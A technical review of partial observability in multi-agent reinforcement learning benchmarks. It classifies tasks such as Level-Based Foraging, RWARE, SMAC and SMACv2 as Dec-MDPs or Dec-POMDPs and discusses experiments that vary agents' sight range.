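| 2s-8x8-3p-2f | 5 × 5 | 39% |
| 4s-11x11-3p-2f | 9 × 9 | 67% |
| 8s-25x25-8p-5f | 17 × 17 | 46% |
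| 7s-30x30-7p-4f | 15 × 15 | 25% |

An observation contains three numbers for every food item and agent: two coordinates and a level. Anything out of view appears as (−1, −1, 0), as does food the team has already collected, so an agent with limited sight cannot tell unseen food from collected food. Coordinates start at (0, 0) in the bottom-left corner of the agent's window, so an agent with a range of 2 always reads its own position as (2, 2) when it is away from the walls.

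Together, two such agents see at most 50 of the 64 cells on an eight-by-eight grid. An item that neither sees could be in any of the other cells or no longer on the grid. The task is therefore a Dec-POMDP and not a Dec-MDP. The version in which each agent sees the whole grid is an MMDP.

This matters for methods that rely on joint observability. In *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration*, Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2025) train agents to predict useful features of their teammates' observations. They assume that the combined observations are enough to tell states apart, but test the method on LBF tasks where this is not always true. In 2s-9x9-3p-2f, for example, the three agents' windows together cover at most 75 of the 81 cells. The predictions can still help, because teammates' observations contain useful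 information even when incomplete.

### Warehouses and pathfinding

In the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), robots carry requested shelves to a workstation and return them to empty places. By default, each robot sees the three-by-three cells around it, which is a sight range of 1. Users can change this with a sensor-range argument, according to the documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *marlware*. The standard task names don't include the range, so two results with the same task name may come from robots with different ranges. In rware-tiny-2ag-hard-v2, for example, "tiny" stands for a warehouse of 10 by 11 cells, "2ag" for two agents and "hard" for half as many requested shelves as agents.

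Two robots with the default range together see at most 18 of the 110 cells in the tiny warehouse. Their observations show whether a visible shelf is requested but nothing about shelves elsewhere, so the task is a Dec-POMDP rather than a Dec-MDP.

Even if each robot's observation range covered the whole warehouse, the task would be a Dec-MDP rather than an MMDP. Robots can drive underneath shelves, and an observation does not show whether a teammate in the same cell as a shelf is carrying it. Each robot does observe whether it is carrying a shelf itself, so the robots' combined observations would determine the state.

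*POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark in which agents have to reach separate goals on a grid without colliding. An agent with observation radius $R$ sees a patch of $(2R+1) \times (2R+1)$ cells. The built-in configurations use $R = 5$, so the patch is $11 \times 11$. Three matrices of this size show the obstacles, the other agents and the agent's own goal. If the goal lies outside the patch, the goal matrix contains a projection that indicates its direction.

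Each agent earns its own reward, so POGEMA fits the Dec-POMDP model only if the team shares the sum of those rewards. The largest built-in map has 64 by 64 cells and at least 64 agents, whose patches could together cover all of it. But the patches overlap when agents stand close together, which can leave obstacles elsewhere unseen, so the environment is not a Dec-MDP. If $R$ were large enough for every agent to see the whole map, their combined observations would determine the state, but no agent would know it alone because observations never include the other agents' goals. Skrynnik and colleagues left these out to model agents that cannot share information.

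### Traffic Junction

In Traffic Junction, cars follow fixed routes through one or more crossings and choose at each step whether to drive on or brake. The original version, from *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016), has a 14-by-14 grid and at most ten cars at a time. Each car sees the 3-by-3 area around it and can send messages to all other cars. With a vision setting of 0, it sees no other cars.

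Later researchers often chose short vision to make communication necessary. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018) sets vision to 0 at every difficulty level for this reason. On the medium level, cars that could not communicate avoided collisions in only 3.4% of runs, compared with 89.3% for the paper's method. *AC2C* (2023) also sets vision to 0, and *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) combines restricted vision with heavier traffic. The same difficulty level can have different grid sizes. *AC2C* uses 6 by 6 cells for the medium level and 9 by 9 for the hard level.

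In the original version, each car's input includes its identity, location and route. The cars' combined inputs therefore give every car's location and route, even at a vision of 0. The reward also depends on how long each car has been on the road, which the input omits. If each car observed this too, the task would be a Dec-MDP at every vision setting.

Zero vision has a different effect in the same 2018 paper's predator-prey task, where several agents search for a stationary prey. An agent learns where the prey is only by landing on it. Until one does, the combined observations don't include the prey's position, just as they don't include the position of unseen food in the corridor, so the task is not a Dec-MDP.

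### Neighbouring joints

Multi-agent MuJoCo divides the body of a simulated robot among several agents, each of which controls one or more joints. The sight range $k$ counts joints along the body. The two-legged runner HalfCheetah has six joints, which form a chain:

back foot – back shin – back thigh – front thigh – front shin – front foot

With one agent per joint and $k = 0$, each agent observes only its own joint. With $k = 1$, the agent at the back thigh also observes the back shin and the front thigh. With $k = 5$, every agent observes every joint. In MaBrax, a related benchmark for the Brax simulator, the range is one joint, and each agent also observes the state of the torso.

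Every joint belongs to some agent, so the team observes every joint at any range. If at least one agent also observes the torso's position and motion, the task is a Dec-MDP even at $k = 0$. Shortening the range then changes which agents observe each part of the state, but the team together still observes all of it.

### StarCraft battles

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of battles from the computer game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit. In the scenario 3s_vs_5z, for example, three Stalkers fight five Zealots controlled by the game. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets the sight range to 9 and the shooting range to 6 for all agents. An agent can therefore see an enemy that is still too far away to shoot, and must move closer to attack it.

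An agent observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of other units within its sight range, as well as the last actions of teammates in that range. It observes a teammate only if the teammate is alive and in range, so it cannot distinguish an out-of-range teammate from a dead one. When an agent sees no teammates, its observation does not show whether it should wait for help or fight alone.

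Pooling the observations would resolve this, because each living agent would contribute its own. But the pooled observations would still not include how soon each allied unit can attack again or how much energy allied healing units have left, both of which are in the state that SMAC provides for training. SMAC is therefore a Dec-POMDP and not a Dec-MDP at any sight range, even though an agent can remember when it last attacked.

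Among these benchmarks, only LBF and multi-agent MuJoCo become MMDPs when the range covers everything:

| Benchmark | Short range | Range that covers everything |
|---|---|---|
| LBF | Dec-POMDP, not a Dec-MDP | MMDP |
| RWARE | Dec-POMDP, not a Dec-MDP | Dec-MDP, not an MMDP |
| POGEMA with a shared reward | Dec-POMDP, not a Dec-MDP | Dec-MDP, not an MMDP |
| Traffic Junction, if each car observes its own time on the road | Dec-MDP, not an MMDP | Dec-MDP, not an MMDP |
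| Multi-agent MuJoCo, if all agents observe the torso | Dec-MDP, not an MMDP | MMDP |
| SMAC | Dec-POMDP, not a Dec-MDP | Dec-POMDP, not a Dec-MDP |

### Limits that are not a distance

Some benchmarks hide certain facts from some agents regardless of distance. In Speaker-Listener, the speaker cannot move but sees the colour of the landmark its teammate, the listener, should reach. The listener sees its own velocity, the relative positions of three landmarks and the speaker's message, but not which landmark is the goal. The speaker has three possible messages and has to learn to use them. The two agents' observations together determine the state, so the task is a Dec-MDP.

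Speaker-Listener is part of the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a collection of tasks that also includes Spread, in which agents have to cover several landmarks without colliding. Researchers use the term "observable" loosely. Papoudakis and colleagues call Spread fully observable, while Papadopoulos and colleagues list it among partially observable tasks. Each agent sees all the positions but only its own velocity. Together the agents can observe the whole state, but no single agent can, so Spread is a Dec-MDP and not an MMDP.

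In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints. Together they see every hand. Whether Hanabi is a Dec-MDP depends on how the modeller treats the deck. If the state includes the order of the remaining cards, the game is not a Dec-MDP, because no player sees that order. If the model instead draws each new card at random from those left, the state doesn't need to include the order, and the game is a Dec-MDP provided that players can also see how many turns remain at the end.

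In Overcooked, cooks prepare and deliver soups in a shared kitchen. The original version shows every cook the whole kitchen, so it is an MMDP, although Papadopoulos and colleagues list it as partially observable. Overcooked V2 can limit each cook's view and make the recipe visible only at certain places. The task is a Dec-MDP if at every moment at least one cook sees the recipe and the cooks together see everything else, but not if the recipe can be out of every cook's sight at once.

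Papadopoulos and colleagues describe two other kinds of limit on what agents observe. In Cooperative Pong, two agents control paddles on opposite sides of a screen, and each sees only its own half. Together they see the whole screen, but a single image does not show which way the ball is moving. The task is a Dec-MDP only if the observations also show the ball's direction, for example by containing several consecutive images. In Capture Target, agents must meet at a target that flickers in and out of view. If it disappears for all of them at once, their combined observations no longer give its position.

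### What else changes with the range

Researchers usually compare sight ranges to learn how missing information affects a team. But changing the range can also change how the benchmark presents information and what the algorithm receives during training.

**Input length.** In RWARE, a robot's observation contains eight values about the robot itself and seven for every cell in its window. At a sight range of $d$, its length is

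$$8 + 7(2d+1)^2.$$

| Sight range | One robot's input | Two robots' inputs joined together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 142 |
| 2 | 183 | 366 |
| 3 | 351 | 702 |
| 5 | 855 | 1,710 |

In some benchmarks, a longer observation range requires a larger input layer. But in Level-Based Foraging (LBF), the input has three values for each agent and each food item, whatever the range. With two agents and two food items, the input has 12 values, and a shorter range only replaces more of them with the code for "not visible".

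**Scaling.** SMAC divides each feature by its maximum value. If the maximum distance is the sight range, an enemy at distance 6 has the value 0.67 at a range of 9 and 0.29 at a range of 21. If a network were trained at one range and used at the other, its distance estimates would be wrong, even with the same units in view. In LBF, changing the range moves the corner where the coordinates start, so the same positions can produce different numbers.

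Samvelyan and colleagues ask researchers not to change SMAC's observations or other settings when evaluating an algorithm, so results at other sight ranges are not directly comparable with standard SMAC scores.

**Action masks.** An action mask lists the actions an agent can currently take. In SMAC, an agent can attack only enemies within its shooting range. Liao and colleagues include a sight range of 3 in their experiments. If the shooting range stays at 6, the agent does not observe an enemy at distance 5, but the mask still allows the agent to attack it. An agent whose value estimates generally favour attacking over moving would therefore shoot at an enemy it cannot see. To hide such enemies, a designer would also have to shorten the shooting range, which would change the task.

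Some action masks give an agent no information beyond its observation. InstaDeep's *RobotWarehouse Environment*, a JAX version of RWARE, also provides a mask, but whether a robot can move forward or load a shelf depends only on cells that an observation range of 1 already covers.

The simulator's full state does not depend on the sight range, but the agents' joined observations do. Liao and colleagues use joined observations as the training state in LBF and RWARE, where the environment does not supply the complete state. They also do so in SMAC, although it has a separate training state.

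When a critic uses the agents' joined observations, a shorter range removes information from training as well as from execution. If neither of two RWARE robots can see a requested shelf, the critic's input doesn't include it either. The team's score may fall because the robots have less information when they act, because the critic evaluates their actions less accurately, or both. At a long range, the joined observations contain many of the same cells twice, so the critic's input grows faster than the information in it. To isolate the effect of a limited range at execution, an experiment would have to give the critic the same full state at every range.

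## Limited sight in the StarCraft benchmark: what it failed to test and what was changed

SMAC is a Dec-POMDP at any sight range, but on many of its maps a team can win while using almost none of its observations. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook et al., 2022; NeurIPS 2023) showed this at a time when trained teams already won nearly every battle on most maps. The paper also introduced a new version of the benchmark and a variant that withholds information from some agents.

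### Why a fixed start makes observations unnecessary

Suppose a task always starts in the same state, and each joint action in a given state always leads to the same next state. A sequence of joint actions $\mathbf{a} = (a^0, \dots, a^{H-1})$ then always produces the same states and the same return $G(\mathbf{a})$. Agents may choose their actions at random or in response to their sensors, but the value of their joint policy is still an average over such sequences:

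$$V(\pi) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} P(\mathbf{a} \mid \pi)\, G(\mathbf{a}) \leq \max_{\mathbf{a}} G(\mathbf{a}).$$

An open-loop policy that plays back the best action sequence reaches this maximum at any sight range, so changing the range cannot change the best achievable return. The range can still affect learning, because a learner has to find a good sequence by trial and error, and observations may help it recognise similar situations.

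In the food example, if the food is always on the left, the two agents can succeed every time without seeing anything. They need sight only if the food's position varies.

SMAC is nearly deterministic. Each map has the same units in the same starting positions in every episode, and the built-in computer opponent follows fixed rules. Ellis and colleagues therefore tested how well a team could do without observations.

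### Open-loop teams

MAPPO and QMIX were each trained in two versions. The closed-loop version received the usual observations and the time step, while the open-loop version received only the time step and the agent's identity. Both could use the full state during training.

Most map names list the units. On 3s5z, for example, each side has three Stalkers and five Zealots, and on 5m_vs_6m five Marines fight six. The results on some of SMAC's 14 maps were:

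| Result | Maps |
|---|---|
| Open-loop MAPPO does as well as closed-loop MAPPO | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| Open-loop MAPPO does clearly worse but still wins often | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| Open-loop MAPPO learns nothing, but open-loop QMIX does well | 2c_vs_64zg |
| Neither open-loop version learns a good policy | 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m |

The successes are stronger evidence than the failures. A team that wins just as often without observations did not need them, but a team that loses may have failed in training to find a sequence of actions that would win. This happened to MAPPO on 2c_vs_64zg, so the last four maps may not require observations either.

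However, the open-loop MAPPO agents still had the action mask, which shows an agent which enemies it can currently attack. Suppose an agent always prefers attacking enemy 1, then attacking enemy 2, then moving right. It walks right until one of them comes into range, attacks it and moves on when it dies. The agent reacts to the battle even though its network receives no observation. The results therefore show only that agents needed little beyond the mask, not that they could repeat a fixed sequence of actions.

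### Predicting values with everything hidden

In a second test, Ellis and colleagues examined what QMIX had learned. They trained three QMIX teams per map and recorded 8,192 episodes from each team for training and 4,096 for evaluation. They then trained a new network to predict the original team's joint Q-values from the same episodes with some or all features set to zero. When all features were hidden, the network could use little more than the time step.

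The table gives the typical prediction error (the root-mean-square error) as a percentage of the average Q-value:

| Map | Everything hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 27m_vs_30m | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| corridor | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 12% | 5.2% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 21% | 14% |

The second column matters because the network makes errors even when no features are hidden. On 5m_vs_6m, that error is already 14%, and hiding all the features adds only about seven percentage points.

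Low errors mean that battles follow a predictable course, but the agents may still need their observations to choose actions. If the average Q-value is 8 and attacking the wrong enemy lowers the expected return by 0.3, the difference is less than 4% of the average. A network could predict the return to within 5% and still fail to identify which enemy to attack. The corridor map may be an example, since its Q-values are fairly predictable but no open-loop team learned to win there.

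### Meaningful partial observability

Even in a task with a random start, hidden information need not create a problem of coordination. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful if one agent observes something that

- is relevant to another agent's current or future choice of action,
- is unknown to that other agent, and
- cannot be inferred from the other agent's own observations.

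The food example with one blind agent passes this test because the first agent sees which side the food is on, and the second needs to know but can't tell from its own observation. If neither agent sees the food, the example fails the test because neither has information the other could use, and the team's difficulty is only a matter of chance.

Since the first case is a Dec-MDP and the second is not, a task can have meaningful partial observability even when the team's combined observations always reveal the state, and can lack it when they do not.

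The third condition must be interpreted carefully when agents can watch each other. The version of the food example where the blind agent waits and follows its teammate should still meet the condition, because the blind agent cannot infer the food's position until its teammate's behaviour reveals it. If this version failed, the definition would exclude the implicit communication that Ellis and colleagues want to test.

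A task without randomness cannot test how agents handle limited sight. An agent that knows the joint policy and the time step can work out the whole state, so its teammates' observations give it no new information.

### Seeing further than one can shoot

Because SMAC's sight range of 9 exceeds its shooting range of 6, agents also have little useful information to share. Each agent sees every enemy it can attack, and every enemy that a teammate at most 3 units away can attack, since 3 + 6 = 9. The two sides start close together, so enemies are easy to find, and each side's units start in a cluster, so teammates see much the same things.

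This lets agents coordinate attacks without sharing information. Concentrating fire on one enemy at a time is an important tactic in StarCraft because a damaged unit keeps fighting until it dies. Agents that see the same enemies can choose the same target by following the same rule.

For example, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to read the benchmark's source code and write a program to control each unit on the original maps. The program could use only that unit's current and past observations and action masks, and its past actions. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, each Zealot ranks the enemy Stalkers it sees by distance, health and shields, and attacks the top-ranked one. The Zealots often attack the same Stalker without exchanging messages.

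The programs won 100% of battles on this map and 99.3% on corridor, two of the four maps where open-loop training had failed. Programs that Codex wrote without seeing the source code won 93% and 94%. Unlike an open-loop team, these programs react to what each unit sees, so winning on these two maps may well require observations. But a team can evidently win on them without any unit knowing what its teammates see.

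### What SMACv2 changed

SMACv2 makes three changes to the battles.

**Random teams.** Each battle draws its units from one of StarCraft's three races. Two common unit types each have a probability of 45% and a special type has 10%:

| Race | Common types | Special type |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | Stalker, Zealot | Colossus, a very powerful unit |
| Terran | Marine, Marauder | Medivac, which heals but cannot attack |
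| Zerg | Zergling, Hydralisk | Baneling, which explodes among its enemies |

The chance that a team of five includes at least one special unit is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. Both sides get the same unit types, and if the enemy team is larger, its extra units come from the same distribution.

Starting positions are random. In some battles, the allied units start at random places on one side and the enemies start at the mirror-image positions on the other. In the rest, the allies start in the centre and the enemies surround them along the four diagonals.

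SMACv2 gives each unit type its own sight and attack ranges from StarCraft II. *HiComm* (2026) lists sight ranges of 10 for a Stalker and 9 for a Marine. In the original benchmark, an agent could order a Zealot to attack an enemy 6 units away, and the game would move it into range. In SMACv2, the agent has to move it into range itself. Ellis and colleagues set a minimum attack range of 2 because attacking with the true range of close-combat units proved too difficult.

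Agents also observe their own position on the map. There are 15 maps, five for each race. Three of each race's maps have equal teams of 5, 10 or 20 units. On the other two, 10 units face 11 and 20 face 23.

With these changes, open-loop MAPPO failed, as intended, to learn a good policy on any of the maps within 10 million training steps, even on those where closed-loop MAPPO and QMIX often won. Hiding all features also raised the error in predicting Q-values by 12 to 18 percentage points on the five-unit maps, compared with at most about 7 on the original maps.

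Ellis and colleagues removed the changes one at a time on the five-unit maps and retrained MAPPO to find out which mattered most. Without random positions, MAPPO won nearly every battle. Restricting the teams to a single unit type also made some battles much easier. Restoring fixed ranges made only a small difference.

SMACv2 mainly tests whether agents can adapt to varied battles. Sight ranges still exceed attack ranges, so agents can see the enemies they could attack. Feed-forward networks did worse than recurrent ones but learned reasonable policies. Later tests on SMAX, a reimplementation of these maps, examine more closely how agents use memory.

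*AgentMixer* (2024) provides more direct evidence that limited sight matters little here. It compared MAPPO agents that had the usual partial view with MAPPO agents that could see the full state even during battles, and they did about equally well. This suggests that a higher score on SMACv2 need not come from handling hidden information better. The extra information could still be useful, since MAPPO may have failed to learn how to use it.

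### The extended partial observability challenge

Ellis and colleagues designed a separate variant to make hidden information matter. It limits who can see each enemy, using a probability $p$ that the researcher chooses:

1. The first agent to see an enemy can always see it when it is in range. If several agents see it first at the same moment, the environment picks one of them at random.
2. Every other agent immediately gets one random draw. With probability $p$, it can see this enemy whenever the enemy is in range.
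3. If the draw fails, the agent receives no information about this enemy for the rest of the battle, even when standing next to it.
4. If the first agent dies, the next agent to have the enemy in range takes its place, and all the others draw again.

Suppose a Stalker spots a badly damaged enemy Zealot. With $p = 0$, only the Stalker sees the Zealot's position and health. Its teammates could use this information to choose a target but cannot observe it, so the task passes the test for meaningful partial observability. The teammates might still infer something from how the Stalker moves and attacks.

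The variant also removes the action mask, which would otherwise reveal hidden enemies by listing them as possible targets. An agent that chooses an impossible attack does nothing for that step. When Ellis and colleagues kept the mask, $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ gave similar results. They think the mask encourages agents to always favour attacking, since no attack can be wasted.

The team has six units against five, and there is one map per race. In battles of five against five, the value of $p$ made less difference, perhaps because agents were still struggling with more basic skills.

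Ellis and colleagues compared three values of $p$. If all six agents are alive and within range, the average number that can see a given enemy is $1 + 5p$:

| $p$ | Agents that can see a given enemy | Win rates of MAPPO and QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Close to solving the task in several cases |
| 0.5 | 3.5 on average | Similar to $p = 0$ |
| 0 | 1 | Low |

The mask is missing in all three cases, so its absence does not explain the difference between them. The result for $p = 0.5$ is surprising because more than half the team can see a typical enemy. One possible explanation is that all six agents see the same enemy only if all five draws succeed, which has a probability of 1/32, so a rule such as "attack the weakest enemy in view" may send agents to different targets. QMIX lost less than MAPPO when $p$ fell from 1 to 0, which Ellis and colleagues tentatively attribute to better use of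 the full state during training.

The gap between $p = 1$ and $p = 0$ may reflect lost firepower as well as lost information. Ellis and colleagues describe $p = 0$ as the case where "only the first ally to see an enemy can target it". If this is literally true, agents cannot concentrate their fire however well they communicate. If agents can attack enemies they do not see, a teammate could copy the first agent's target and recover some of the loss.

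The earlier argument that more information cannot hurt does not strictly apply here either. At $p = 0$, an agent that sees an enemy knows that no living teammate can see it. At $p = 1$, the agent sees more enemies but cannot tell which agent saw each one first, so it cannot always work out what it would have observed at $p = 0$.

### MessySMAC: wrong readings instead of missing ones

*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) introduced MessySMAC, which keeps the original maps and the agents' field of view but makes their sensors unreliable. With probability $\phi$, the measured values in an observation change sign, so an enemy on the right appears to be on the left. Each battle also begins with $K$ random steps, during which the enemy can attack.

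The random steps at the start of a battle are essential because they put the units in different positions each time, so the agents have to use their readings. If every battle started and continued in the same way, wrong readings could not lower the best achievable win rate, because an open-loop policy, which ignores all readings, could achieve it.

The noise in MessySMAC may destroy less information than it seems to, because correct distances and health values are never negative. An agent that reads a distance of −0.5 could in principle recognise the error and reverse it. MessySMAC therefore tests whether agents learn to cope with noisy sensors, while a shorter sight range tests what they do when a sensor provides no information.

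Phan and colleagues also use noise to show how training with the full state can mislead a team. In Dec-Tiger, the task with a tiger behind one of two doors, each agent hears the correct side with a probability of 85%. Opening the safe door together earns 20 in their version, and opening the tiger's door together costs 50. Suppose the tiger is on the right, but one agent has heard it on the left and the other on the right. A value function that sees the state gives opening the left door a value of 20. The agents' evidence is evenly balanced, so the true expected reward for either door is

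$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 20 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot (-50) = -15.$$

AERIAL replaces the state in QMIX's mixing network with the memories of the agents' recurrent networks. In a four-step version of Dec-Tiger, where the best possible average return is 4.8, AERIAL averaged about 0. The methods that used the state averaged about −15, because their agents opened a door without listening first.

The same pattern appeared in MessySMAC with $\phi = 0.15$ and $K = 10$. After two million steps, AERIAL had the highest win rate on all six maps, and MAPPO had made notable progress on only one. On the original versions of these maps, AERIAL was only competitive with the other methods. The win rates of AERIAL, QMIX and QPLEX all fell as $\phi$ or $K$ increased. *HyPOLE* (2026) uses the benchmark with similar settings, keeping $\phi$ at 0.15 and setting $K$ to 10 or 12, depending on the map.

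### Current scores

The best win rates found for trained teams across several SMACv2 maps come from *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its method, MACA, changes how a central critic judges an agent's action. The critic considers the agent's contribution alone, as part of a closely related group and as part of the whole team, and learns how much weight to give each. All the methods in the table trained for 10 million steps:

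| Map | MACA | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 79.0% | 56.5% | 54.2% |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 74.4% | 50.5% | 57.7% |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 63.4% | 42.3% | 37.5% |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 75.8% | 53.0% | 38.0% |
| Terran, 10 against 10 | 75.0% | 40.0% | 34.7% |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 62.9% | 39.8% | 21.8% |

MACA's win rate is 21 to 35 percentage points higher than MAPPO's, although its agents receive no additional information during battles. Much of MAPPO's shortfall on these maps is therefore due to how it learns rather than its agents' limited sight.

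More recent work has not clearly raised these scores. *MAGIC* (2026) reports 66.5% on the Protoss map with five units per side, compared with 47.5% for MAPPO and 36.8% for QMIX in the same experiments. MAPPO's score there is nine points lower than in the table, so the training conditions probably differ and the two new methods are hard to compare. *MASTARS* (2026) reports that the SMACv2 teams it used to collect training data also fell well short of winning every battle.

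Another approach lets agents communicate. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning with Adaptive Skill Synthesis* (2025) controls the units with vision-language models, which process both images and text. Agents relay what they have seen through chains of teammates. The paper reports win rates up to 30% higher than those of leading learning algorithms on maps with equal teams. Because its agents act on more than their own observations, the method addresses a different problem from the Dec-POMDP without communication.

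In SMACv2, a team can also increase its return without winning more often, because the benchmark rewards damage to enemies as well as victory. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its method earned slightly higher returns than QMIX on this benchmark but won about as many battles.

SMACv2 is thus partly solved on maps with equal teams of 5 or 10. Some random starts may be impossible to win, so the best possible win rate is unknown, and 79% could be closer to it than it looks. The original baselines won very few battles on the harder maps, where the enemy has extra units, especially with 20 units against 23. The newer results above do not cover these maps.

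The extended challenge seems to have no published scores after the original baselines. Judging by those baselines, the version with $p = 1$ is close to solved on some maps, but the recommended version with $p = 0$ remains largely unsolved.

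## Experiments that vary the sight range

Another way to study limited sight is to train the same algorithm on the same task at several sight ranges. A longer range that only adds information cannot lower the best achievable return, so a team that does worse with it has failed to learn a better policy that was available. Teams often do worse with a longer range, although some benefit greatly.

### Foraging with a full and a limited view

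In the 2021 version of their benchmark study, Papoudakis and colleagues compared a view of the whole grid with a sight range of 2 on two of their Level-Based Foraging (LBF) tasks. A return of 1 means that the team collected all the food.

The table shows the highest return during training and the average return over all evaluations during training. The average also reflects how fast the team learned. Each number is a mean over five runs with different random seeds, and each cell gives the full-view result first, then the result for a range of 2.

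| Algorithm | 8x8, two agents: highest | 8x8: average | 10x10, three agents: highest | 10x10: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.86 | 0.54 / 0.69 |
| VDN | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.40 / 0.64 |
| QMIX | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.32 / 0.67 |
| IPPO | 1.00 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.50 | 0.98 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.62 |
| MAPPO | 1.00 / 0.85 | 0.95 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.72 | 0.91 / 0.66 |

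IQL, VDN and QMIX had higher average returns with the short range on both grids, and QMIX's average roughly doubled. IPPO and MAPPO did worse with the short range by every measure. On the larger grid, IQL learned faster at a range of 2, but its highest return fell from 0.93 to 0.86.

Missing information explains little of the drop in IPPO's and MAPPO's scores. MAA2C, a simpler actor-critic method with a central critic, reached 0.96 on the larger grid with a sight range of 2. The best joint policy at that range therefore earns at least about 0.96, so MAPPO scored only 0.72 mostly because it failed to learn a better policy.

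Training length may partly explain the split between algorithms. IPPO and MAPPO trained for 20 million steps, and the three value-based methods trained for 2 million. Although the value-based methods reuse past experience, they had less time to learn which parts of a full view matter.

The short range may also have helped IQL, VDN and QMIX by making positions easier to interpret. With a short range, coordinates start at the corner of the agent's window, so away from the walls, food at (3, 2) is always next to the agent on the same side. With a full view, an agent has to compare its position with the food's.

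Papoudakis and colleagues also trained agents with separate networks, but those results are unreliable. For QMIX on the smaller grid with a full view, their tables list an average return of 0.90 and a highest return of 0.57, but an average cannot exceed the highest value.

### The sight-range dilemma

Later work treated the choice of sight range as a dilemma, because agents miss information they need when the range is short and receive much they don't need when it is long. Guan, Chen and colleagues gave an example in their 2022 paper introducing MASIA, a communication method. According to Liao and colleagues' summary, QMIX agents in Traffic Junction did better with a limited range than with a very short one or a view of everything.

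An extended version of the paper, *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (2023), applies the same idea to messages. If every agent broadcasts what it sees, the others have to find the relevant parts among many redundant ones. MASIA's agents share an encoder that combines all the messages into one compact representation. The encoder is trained to make this representation sufficient for reconstructing what the whole team observes and useful for choosing actions.

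*Complementary Attention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Zhang et al., 2023) introduced the term "sight range dilemma". Its method, CAMA, is for teams whose members change from one episode to the next. Each agent ranks the units and objects around it by learned attention weights and focuses on the most relevant. A coach with a global view sends messages to make up for what the agent cannot see.

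MASIA and CAMA give agents information from outside their own field of view, so a team that must act on local histories alone cannot use them during execution. Such a team can still train with a better-chosen sight range.

### A rule that chooses the range

Liao and colleagues let an algorithm make that choice. Their method, Dynamic Sight Range Selection (DSR), treats each candidate range as an option with an unknown payoff, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. At the start of episode $e$, it gives each range $d$ the score

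$$\text{UCB}_e(d) = \hat{X}_e(d) + c \sqrt{\frac{\log \min(e, w)}{N_e(d, w)}},$$

and all agents use the range with the highest score for the whole episode. Here $N_e(d,w)$ is the number of times the rule chose $d$ in the last $w$ episodes, and $\hat{X}_e(d)$ is the average return in those episodes. The experiments use $c = 2$ and $w = 5{,}000$.

Suppose that in the last 5,000 episodes, a range of 6 averaged 0.8 over 4,000 episodes, a range of 4 averaged 0.6 over 900, and a range of 2 averaged 0.5 over 100. The scores are about 0.89, 0.79 and 1.08, so the rule picks a range of 2, which tests whether that range is still worse. The window drops old episodes because the best range may change as the agents improve.

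The rule never settles on a single range. With two ranges whose averages differed by a steady 0.1, it would still use the worse one in nearly a fifth of episodes. Agents therefore train on a mixture of ranges, and after training they keep the range with the highest recent average.

When Liao and colleagues varied the sight range in the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), they set cells beyond the chosen range to zero so that the input length stayed the same. In SMAC, they divided distances by 9 at every range so that a given number always stood for the same distance.

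The experiments cover 28 settings, with QMIX trained on five seeds in each. In each setting, one team always used the longest range available and the other used DSR to choose among ranges up to that maximum. The table shows a selection of the results, each given as a mean followed by the spread between seeds. LBF results are returns between 0 and 1, RWARE results are delivery counts, and SMAC results are win rates.

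| Task | Longest range | Fixed at the longest range | DSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBF 10x10, 4 agents, 2 items, cooperative | 6 | 0.972 ± 0.037 | 0.957 ± 0.040 |
| | 10 | 0.769 ± 0.384 | 0.925 ± 0.064 |
| LBF 10x10, 4 agents, 4 items, cooperative | 6 | 0.277 ± 0.194 | 0.772 ± 0.068 |
| | 10 | 0.338 ± 0.339 | 0.798 ± 0.050 |
| RWARE tiny, 2 robots | 3 | 5.846 ± 1.426 | 11.900 ± 6.474 |
| | 5 | 1.486 ± 1.361 | 4.762 ± 4.702 |
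| RWARE small, 2 robots | 3 | 0.182 ± 0.359 | 0.036 ± 0.072 |
| SMAC 3s5z | 9 | 0.854 ± 0.086 | 0.854 ± 0.051 |
| | 21 | 0.784 ± 0.156 | 0.736 ± 0.069 |
| SMAC 10m_vs_11m | 9 | 0.402 ± 0.220 | 0.540 ± 0.061 |
| | 21 | 0.186 ± 0.262 | 0.680 ± 0.066 |
| SMAC MMM2 | 9 | 0.690 ± 0.122 | 0.736 ± 0.076 |
| | 15 | 0.572 ± 0.113 | 0.648 ± 0.094 |
| | 21 | 0.190 ± 0.266 | 0.714 ± 0.101 |

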